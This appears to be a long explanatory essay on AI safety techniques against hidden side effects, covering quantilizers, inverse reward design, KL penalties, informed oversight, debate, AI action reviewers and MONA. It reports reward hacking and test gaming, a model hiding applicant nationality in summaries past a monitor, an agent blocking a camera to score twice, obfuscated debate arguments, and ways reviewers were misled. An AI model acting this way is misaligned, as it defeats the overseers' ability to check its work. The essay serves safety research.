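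Carey tested quantilizers in three simple computer games with deliberately faulty objectives. One objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the ordinary agents in all three games. They clearly outperformed plain imitation of people only in the hopping game, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in the pinball game.

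The main difficulty, according to Taylor et al. (2016), is finding a distribution where a random draw is safe and a random draw from the top 1% is likely to accomplish the task. If nobody has come close to solving a problem, human attempts at it could easily be safe but useless.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building the distribution from a language model trained on human writing. Designers could prompt the model to write as a good person explaining how to do the task. Asking for an exceptionally capable person, or sampling more plans and keeping only the best, would move the AI away from ordinary human plans. The model might also write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. The post concludes that quantilizing adds danger roughly in proportion to the power it adds.

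### Typical things made in typical ways

A quantilizer treats an option as familiar if trusted people would fairly often choose it. Another approach compares the option with examples of what people want. Taylor et al. describe an AI trained to make screwdrivers using 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might also accept an extremely tiny screwdriver. In that case, the AI will make tiny screwdrivers if they are cheaper.

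Taylor et al. propose that the AI learn a "conservative concept", which excludes such edge cases. Here, an option is familiar only if it resembles the examples even in ways that the AI didn't need for distinguishing screwdrivers from other things. If the concept is too narrow, only the original 10,000 examples will qualify, and even a very good copy might be excluded because the AI can detect a slight difference in the paint. They leave open how to find a sensible middle ground and whether a natural one exists.

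A conservative concept of the product may not be enough, because an ordinary-looking product can come from a strange process. *conservative concept* therefore adds conservative planning, which favours normal ways of producing normal results. That would help with the reconstructing importer, where only the method is unusual.

### Caution about things missing from the training environment

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, judge familiarity by the environment a designer had in mind. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers that it cross dirt instead of grass. She writes a reward for those conditions but forgets that the robot might encounter lava.

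The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It considers a candidate for the true reward plausible if following the written reward in the training environment would also have scored well on that candidate. The training environment had no lava, so it provides no evidence about whether the designer would penalise lava, ignore it or like it. The robot then finds each route's lowest score under any plausible reward and chooses the route for which that score is highest.

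In this invented example, a robot gets 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one patch of an unknown material, while the long route takes 8 steps over dirt. The robot considers three possible values for the unknown patch.

| Value of the unknown patch | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 26 | 12 |
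| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximised the average would cross the patch. The cautious robot takes the long route, whether the patch is lava or something the designer would have loved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

In their simulations, far fewer robots entered lava with this method than when they followed the written reward literally. Both approaches did worse when the robot first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot then had a fair chance of mistaking at least one patch of lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer the plausible rewards from behaviour planned on those labels instead of on the raw observations, which was harder. A robot can be cautious about lava only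 if its description of the world distinguishes lava from things it knows. Similarly, if an overseer's form records only an importer's inputs, outputs and speed, a new mechanism can look familiar.

### Assuming the worst of unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extends worst-case reasoning from what people want to how the world works. The paper's agent assigns probabilities to many candidate models of the world based on what it has observed. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 95%, and then picks the course of action with the best worst-case result across those models. It can also let a mentor act in its place.

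An event is familiar to this agent if it has already happened. Suppose an event $E$ has never happened. The true model of the world has a twin that makes identical predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both models equally well. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the twin, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every course of action has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

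Nobody has to describe $E$, or even be able to recognise it. Let $w$ be the probability the agent first gives the true model, and let $c_E$ be the twin's probability as a fraction of that. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}.$$

If $w$ is 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.01, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.99995 to make this probability 99%. The result also requires that the true model is among the agent's candidates and that working out whether $E$ has happened is not too complex.

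When the AI defers to the mentor, she acts herself instead of judging the AI's proposal. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions even if she would never stumble into it herself. For example, an overseer who would happily approve the reconstructing importer might never have written one. The mentor's own actions could therefore be a better guide than her opinion of an unfamiliar proposal.

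The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, the agent learns to favour the reward of 1. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to her falls to zero. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent would need an impractical amount of computation in any complicated world.

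Almost any action is an unprecedented event if described in enough detail, for example as importing a particular customer's archive at 3:07 on a Tuesday. An agent that treated all such events as possible disasters could hardly act. If the agent gives complicated models low probabilities, $\beta$ in effect sets how simple an event's description must be for the agent to treat it as a possible disaster.

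### Why an imitation of people may not be enough

AI developers already use a form of conservatism. They first train a language model to predict text that people have written, and then train it further to earn rewards. In that second stage, they often penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. If the new model takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the original takes it with probability $b(a)$, the divergence is

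$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}.$$

If the new model always does something that the original would do with probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. A limit of 10 therefore allows behaviour that the original would show about once in 22,000 tries. Similarly, a quantilizer's divergence from the trusted distribution is at most $\ln(1/q)$, which is about 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01.

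*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a limit can fail when the original model only imitates the people the designers trust. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't reliably predict what those people would do, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. Simple behaviour should be especially hard for it to rule out. The new model can then choose a simple way of earning rewards without moving far from the imitator, even if its behaviour is very different from the people's.

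Training the imitator on more human actions helps surprisingly little. In the paper's idealised setting, an agent can wait for a simple kind of event that has never happened before and then switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy. The more briefly the event and the objective can be described, the less the agent has to diverge from the imitator to do this. As the imitator learns from more data, the simplest kind of event that is still new takes longer to describe, but the length of the description grows extremely slowly.

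Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything like this happens in practice by training an AI to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitation of human behaviour. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1, and the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back.

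When total divergence over the conversation was limited to 20, the teacher used much of that allowance early to establish the silence. Staying silent then added little divergence, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With a limit of 10, the teacher moved towards silence less consistently. A language model that compared transcripts chose the original Mixtral teacher over the limit-20 teacher 89% of the time and over the limit-10 teacher 85% of the time.

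Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student in this way. If they are right, the AI stayed within 10 of the imitation but was more than 10 from real teachers. The experiment supports the claim that a penalty of this kind can permit simple, unhelpful behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't show the catastrophic failure that the theory allows, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show it.

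The proposed remedy is to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose the imitator has three equally plausible models of a teacher, which assign silence probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0. An ordinary imitator uses the average, 0.07, so an AI that always chose silence would have a divergence from it of only 2.7. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability, 0, so the divergence is infinite. If one of the plausible models is correct, an AI's divergence from the real teacher is no greater than its divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

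The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to approximate this imitator well. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping an AI from doing radically inhuman things could limit how far it surpasses people.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers from language models

Several recent methods apply similar ideas to language models, mostly to "Best-of-$N$" selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a second model, called a reward model, picks the one it scores highest. The selection formula describes this kind of search. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that performance can fall when $N$ is large, because the search finds answers that the reward model overrates. They also give a cautious selection rule whose performance does not fall as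 $N$ grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers another such rule, on the grounds that the reward model is more likely to overrate answers that the first model would rarely give.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that rules of this kind penalise all unusual answers alike, including some that really are better. They instead base each answer's penalty on how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is larger for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract this error from the reward model's score.

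Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, wrote 512 answers to each question in three sets of reasoning problems. The network had learned only from answers to questions like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Percentage of correct answers | Reward score, best $N$ | Reward score, $N = 512$ | Reward score and familiarity, $N = 512$ | Familiarity alone, $N = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
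| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

More search made the reward model's choices worse on all three sets, and penalising unfamiliar answers prevented much of this decline. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score and picking the most typical answer worked better. This doesn't mean that familiar answers are best in general, because the reward model was evidently very unreliable on the varied reasoning problems at $N = 512$.

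This kind of caution, too, depends on which differences the system's measure of familiarity detects. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own measure.

The questions had known answers, and the harm was a wrong answer that the reward model had overrated. The results support using unfamiliarity as a warning that apparent merit may not be real. They provide no evidence about correct answers that have harmful side effects.

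Developers can apply similar caution during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the model's earlier behaviour, so that the reward model scores fewer unfamiliar answers.

Penalties can also target specific bad habits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that detects such habits during training and adds penalties for them as they appear. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and produced better answers than the reward model alone. It also leaves unusual but good answers alone, whereas a penalty on unfamiliarity may discourage them. However, the system can't prevent a bad habit from appearing, and it works only on habits it can detect in the model's output.

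### What the overseer gives up

People want a powerful search partly because it can find things they would never have thought of, and conservatism works against exactly those options. If people would propose a certain cure for a disease once in 10 million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ proposes it at most once in 100,000. The same reasoning applies to benefits that nobody can check. If $G(a)$ is an unseen benefit that is never negative, then

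$$\mathbb{E}_Q[G] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[G],$$

which is the bound on hidden cost with $G$ in place of $C$. Because the bound requires no knowledge of the consequences, it can't limit the bad ones without also limiting the good ones.

How much an overseer loses by restricting the choice to familiar options depends on the task. If she needs an importer, she loses little by accepting one that a good programmer might have written. But if she wants a treatment for a disease that no existing drug helps, every familiar option may be nearly worthless. In the Canadian drug study, a ban on first-in-class drugs would have excluded nearly two-thirds of the real advances.

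Some AI researchers think any filter that blocks harmful surprising solutions must also block good ones. They argue that people call a surprising solution clever when they like the result and cheating when they don't, but that in both cases the AI has found an unexpected way to satisfy the stated goal.

The reply is that cheating differs from mere strangeness because it exploits a gap between the stated goal and what people want. Someone who knows more about what people want can sometimes detect that gap. Suppose an AI is asked to design a fast, cheap coffee machine, and its designers don't tell it that the machine should also be quiet. If the design is deafening, the stated goal has failed to capture something they want. A strange but quiet machine passes, so this check doesn't penalise strangeness.

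The reply works only if the extra requirement is something people really want. A requirement that the machine contain a heating element might reflect only what designers expect, and would exclude a good machine that heats water in another way. The reply also depends on someone having thought to check for noise. So it seems right about side effects that people can name and test, and the objection seems right about the rest. When nobody knows what to check, unfamiliarity may be the only warning available, but it doesn't distinguish a cure from a disaster.

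### Whether an option can earn familiarity

The loss would be smaller if novel options could become familiar after a trial. This can happen with Cohen and Hutter's agent, because an event is no longer unprecedented once the mentor has caused it. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* could ask its designer about lava. In both cases, a person has to take responsibility for the first step, and she may know no more than the AI about its consequences.

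A more gradual approach is to let the trusted distribution change. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that its standard for fairly good work rises over time. The post's author was not very reassured, because a gradual path could still lead from ordinary human behaviour to a dangerous system.

The quantilizer bound weakens if designers use an AI's picks as the trusted distribution for the next round. If the AI picks from the top 10% each time, an option can be 1,000 times as likely after three rounds as it was at the start, so the bound allows average hidden harm of up to 1,000 times the original level. People can reduce the harms they notice by following up on each round's picks and discarding the harmful ones, but other harms can keep multiplying.

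Time in use isn't enough to make an option familiar. After a year without complaints, a company would still know almost nothing about whether the reconstructing importer changes figures in contracts, unless someone had compared the imported figures with the originals. Even then, it would have no evidence about harms nobody had looked for.

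## Ways to bring hidden costs into view before approval

An impact penalty or a preference for familiar options gives an overseer some protection from costs she never learns about. She can also try to uncover hidden costs before she approves an option. If the AI already knows about a cost, she needs a way to get that information from it. If nobody knows, somebody has to search for the cost or try the option on a small scale.

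### What the overseer has to know

Christiano introduced the informed oversight problem with an example about plagiarism. An overseer wants an AI to create original art, but she can't tell an original picture from a copy of an obscure one. A copy earns the same rating for less effort, so training on her ratings favours copying. The AI has information about where its picture came from, but without that information she would have to compare the picture with every one the AI could have copied.

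jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem formally. Agent A produces an output $y$, the overseer B gives it a score $B(y)$, and A receives that score as its reward. Let $U(y)$ be the output's true value to B. Pursuing the score is the same as pursuing the value, from A's point of view, if $B(y)$ is an "efficient" estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A. Roughly, this means that A cannot predict any error in the score:

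$$\mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] = B(y) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ that A might produce,}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the expected value given everything A knows. If A knows that an importer with a score of 100 has a flaw that will cost 70, the left side is 30 and the condition fails.

The condition is a little stricter than necessary. If B overrated every output by the same amount, the output with the best score would still be the best. So B needs only the parts of A's knowledge that would change A's judgment of which output is better.

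B can be smarter than A and still be unable to judge A's output. In one of jessicat's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has several solutions and outputs only part of its answer. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds won't match A's part, so B can't tell whether that part belongs to a complete solution. B could inspect A's reasoning as well as its output, but B would have to understand how A works internally.

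Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes using a large penalty to make up for a small chance of detection. Suppose an AI can save one unit of effort by copying one of a million existing pictures instead of making its own. An overseer who compares the AI's picture with one of the million at random will catch a copy one time in a million, so the penalty must be more than a million units for the expected penalty to exceed the effort saved. This works only if the AI understands the penalty and the overseer knows a set of clues that always includes one that would expose the copying. The million pictures are such a set for art, but for an untried option, nobody may know what the set should contain.

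### Asking the AI to explain

A much simpler approach is to ask the AI how its option works and what side effects it will have. This takes little effort and could reveal side effects that the AI knows about and has no reason to hide. Deng and colleagues found that coding agents had recognised the risk in about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, so an AI does sometimes know something that asking could reveal. Asking won't reveal side effects that the AI has not foreseen.

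The overseer's rating may depend on the AI's explanation. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the AI for the rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose an importer would be rated 9 if the explanation left out the two-dot flaw and 4 if the explanation mentioned it, and a complete explanation earns a bonus of 2. The AI then gets 9 for leaving out the flaw and 6 for mentioning it. A bonus of more than 5 would fix this, but the overseer can't know how large a bonus is needed without knowing how bad the omitted facts are.

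A complete list of side effects would also be far too long to read, so the AI has to choose what to include. A forum user, Eli, sketched a system that simulates many plans, ranks them using a model of what people want, and explains the top-ranked ones in very simple terms, pointing out the consequences that the person using it would probably dislike most. Eli notes that if the model lacks something important to people, a plan that destroys it can rank highly, and the system won't warn anyone because it uses the same model to choose its warnings.

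In some cases, a reviewer may do better without the AI's explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer that decides whether a coding agent may run a command. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's messages, because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse on a set of real dangerous actions, though the command results may have caused part of the decline.

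### Refusing what the overseer cannot follow

Some researchers worry that a capable AI could search for a harmful plan that has an ordinary, reassuring explanation. A natural reply is that the overseer can refuse any plan she doesn't understand.

An overseer who refuses confusing options may still approve harmful ones that seem clear. Suppose a search produces 1,000 harmful plans and she would find the explanations for 1% of them convincing. She would refuse 990, but the AI could still propose the other ten. At the same rate, a search that produced a million harmful plans would leave 10,000.

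Another reply is that training should remove an AI that aims to do harm, because balancing harm against approval should earn it slightly less approval than an AI that pursues approval alone. But training doesn't reliably find the AI that earns the most approval. And an AI that pursued only approval could still exploit mistakes in the overseer's judgement, regardless of whether this caused harm.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes rewarding the AI for spreading its choices across the options the overseer rates highly, instead of settling on one that might be bad. This would help if bad options were rare among them. A commenter replied that they could easily be common, because a good plan may have to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle bug can often do its other steps in several ways. Suppose a ten-step plan works only if each step is done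 in one particular way. If a bug in the first step means it no longer matters which of two ways the AI does each of the other nine, there are $2^9 = 512$ bad plans for one good one.

As Christiano described, refusing unexplained options also means permanently losing those that work for reasons nobody can easily discover. Better tools might help the overseer understand today's proposals, but by then a more capable AI may be making proposals that are even harder to understand. A company that refuses unexplained options may also fall behind competitors that don't, and feel pressure to relax the rule. It makes more sense to refuse these options when a mistake would be very harmful or permanent than to refuse them everywhere.

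People seem more willing to turn down a plan than a single step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

### Critics and debate

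An overseer can also reward a second AI for finding harmful side effects of the first AI's proposal. As AI improves, the search for side effects can then improve along with the search for benefits.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AIs to compete in this way. Given a question or a proposed action, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole proposal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it:

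- The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
- The author traces the function's steps and argues that the value is right.
- The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library.
- The author cites the library's documentation.
- The reviewer replies that the company uses a different version of the library.

A person can now settle the dispute by checking the version number. Similarly, a critic could demonstrate the suspected two-dot flaw with an archive built to exploit it.

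Irving and colleagues show that debate with perfect play could answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Some of these problems may take an enormous amount of time to solve. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power.

A critic can also share the first AI's blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make AIs' outputs more alike than those of different people. If each critic misses 20% of harmful side effects, three critics whose mistakes are independent will all miss a given one only 0.8% of the time, but three that make identical mistakes will still miss 20%.

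### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In tests of debate with human debaters and judges, researchers found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument so long that neither side can find the fatal error in it. Barnes and Christiano, who report this in *Debate update*, call it the obfuscated arguments problem, and more careful rules did not solve it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be a product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number $X$ and argues that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without making progress on a problem nobody can solve. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, but for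 every physics question they were studying, they found arguments of this kind that were much harder to recognise.

A debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Each claim looks reasonable on its own, but if the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only about 1 in 1,000. If a 1,000-step argument has one false step, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it.

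An AI could defend an option with thousands of small claims about its safety. A critic might be confident from long experience that something is wrong but unable to point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her argument into claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a claim for further debate and has to say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she can't find a mistake in his probabilities, Bob wins.

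With RSA-2048, Bob might assign 50% to each of the two claims. Alice can't reliably say which probability is too low, because she would need to know more about where the factors are. Bob's probabilities don't support her conclusion, so she loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing power comparable to his. An honest Alice can win too, but only if she has a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its claims. Such changes matter when an argument needs 100 independent claims to all be true. Its conclusion is 90% likely if each claim is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely if each is 99% likely, and a human judge could hardly tell 99.9% from 99%.

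In effect, whoever proposes the option bears the burden of proof. A programmer could meet it with many overlapping tests, so that no single test has to be decisive. But the protocol rejects a safe option if the only arguments for it are unstable. This is a more selective form of refusal, and it will sometimes exclude good novel options for which nobody has enough evidence.

The result is theoretical, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce an honest Bob. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

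### How much AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions are already widely used. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each worked with a coding agent and received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous requests that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

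Adding human review to the AI's review helped very little. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the AI's. The commands the AI missed seem to have been harder for people too.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer at OpenAI. The companies used different tests, so these results can't show which reviewer is better.

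| Reviewer and test | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: one dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 89% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of agents doing more than users had authorised | 83% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 94.3% |
| OpenAI: invented cases of agents going too far | 90.3% |
| OpenAI: invented cases of agents following an attacker's hidden instructions | 99.3% |
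| OpenAI: a hard monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |

The 83% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 70% to 90%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic could have caught more by using only its faster first check, which missed 6.6% of these cases, but that check also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

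We can learn little from these rates about flaws in the code an agent writes. OpenAI's agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer sees only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, 713 get the reviewer's approval and 7 do not. An agent could write an importer with the two-dot flaw without triggering a review. Anthropic's system also lets agents edit a project's files without review, on the grounds that people can inspect the changes later.

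Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving commands, and an AI hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, adds that mistakes are especially likely in adversarial or unusual situations.

OpenAI has also tested an AI that reviews code. It caught a large share of the serious bugs in the test set, even when it used far less computing power than the agent that wrote the code. However, when the reviewer had less time to reason, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test set contained only bugs that people had already found, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether the reviewer's other findings were correct.

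### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Training can also make an AI less likely to learn strategies that an overseer can't follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take whatever action leads to the most reward over a whole task. An early action can therefore earn credit for a high reward much later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA gives each action credit only for its own immediate reward and for the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

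$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer could foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it had no incentive to make the tests easy, because the reward for passing them was not credited to the test-writing step. The MONA-trained model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

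In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The MONA agent didn't use nationality.

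The last experiment used a small gridworld, where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed in the released data for one version of this experiment that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

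The method works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent then again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because this improved the copy's decisions.

This result complicates Christiano's idea of giving ratings with hindsight. If the overseer can't recognise a bad outcome even afterwards, rewarding outcomes encourages the AI to find strategies that only appear to work. Ratings based on foresight avoid that incentive, but they penalise fewer side effects because the overseer has to anticipate them.

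Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. MONA would reward an importer with the two-dot flaw, because the importer is a single piece of code that looks good to the overseer. MONA also removes only the training incentive for long, opaque strategies, so an agent might still pursue one for other reasons.

MONA also limits performance. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players, who later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with MONA would find such a move very hard, if not impossible, to learn. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is good. But when the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy with a high score may be either a discovery or a mistake in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because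 they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval in the gridworld with approval that a model had learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so more training might help. It is also too early to call learned approval safe, because the behavior of an agent that rarely completes the task is little evidence of how it would behave once it was able to.

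### Small reversible trials

When nobody can work out what an option does, people can try it on a small scale and keep a way to undo it. For example, the company could run the reconstructing importer alongside the old one for a month, keep all the original archives, and compare the two importers' documents. A changed figure would show up in the comparison even if nobody had thought to look for one.

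Suppose each trial independently does harm with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 300$, this gives the 1% limit that applied to the 300 ordinary archives. A trial of that size will usually miss rarer harms, which can do a great deal of damage once many people use the option.

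| True rate of harm | Chance that 300 trials reveal it | Expected harms in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 100 |

Expanding in stages limits the damage. If $n$ uses have gone well and the rate of harm is at most $3/n$, the company should expect no more than $3k$ harms in the next $kn$ uses. If it doubles the total at each stage, $k$ is 1 and the limit is 3. If it goes straight from 300 uses to a million more, the limit is 10,000.

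These figures assume that people notice every harm. If they notice only a quarter of them, the bound after 300 apparently clean trials is four times as high, at 4%. The figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. If each customer makes all its archives in the same way, 300 archives from ten customers may be closer to ten trials than to 300, and the bound after ten clean trials is 26%.

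Some harms occur only under particular conditions. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. This happened most often when the agent was running without a sandbox or automatic review, tried to create a temporary home folder by changing the home folder setting, and deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. Thousands of trials with the usual protections could easily have failed to reveal this problem.

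Adding more trials doesn't help with slow harms either. A one-year trial can't reveal damage that takes four years to appear, however many people take part. The typical four-year wait for a new drug's first safety event probably reflects both slow harms and rare ones.

Other harms depend on how widely an option is used. Attackers may not bother to study a new importer that only one company uses, but if half the industry adopts it, a single crafted archive could work against thousands of targets, so a flaw that did no damage in the trial becomes worth exploiting. Widespread use can also cause harm by itself, as when a trading strategy that works for one investor destabilises a market once everyone follows it.

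Some options cannot be tried and then undone. A company can delete an importer and restore its files from a backup, but people who release an engineered microbe may be unable to remove it, so even the first trial could do permanent harm.
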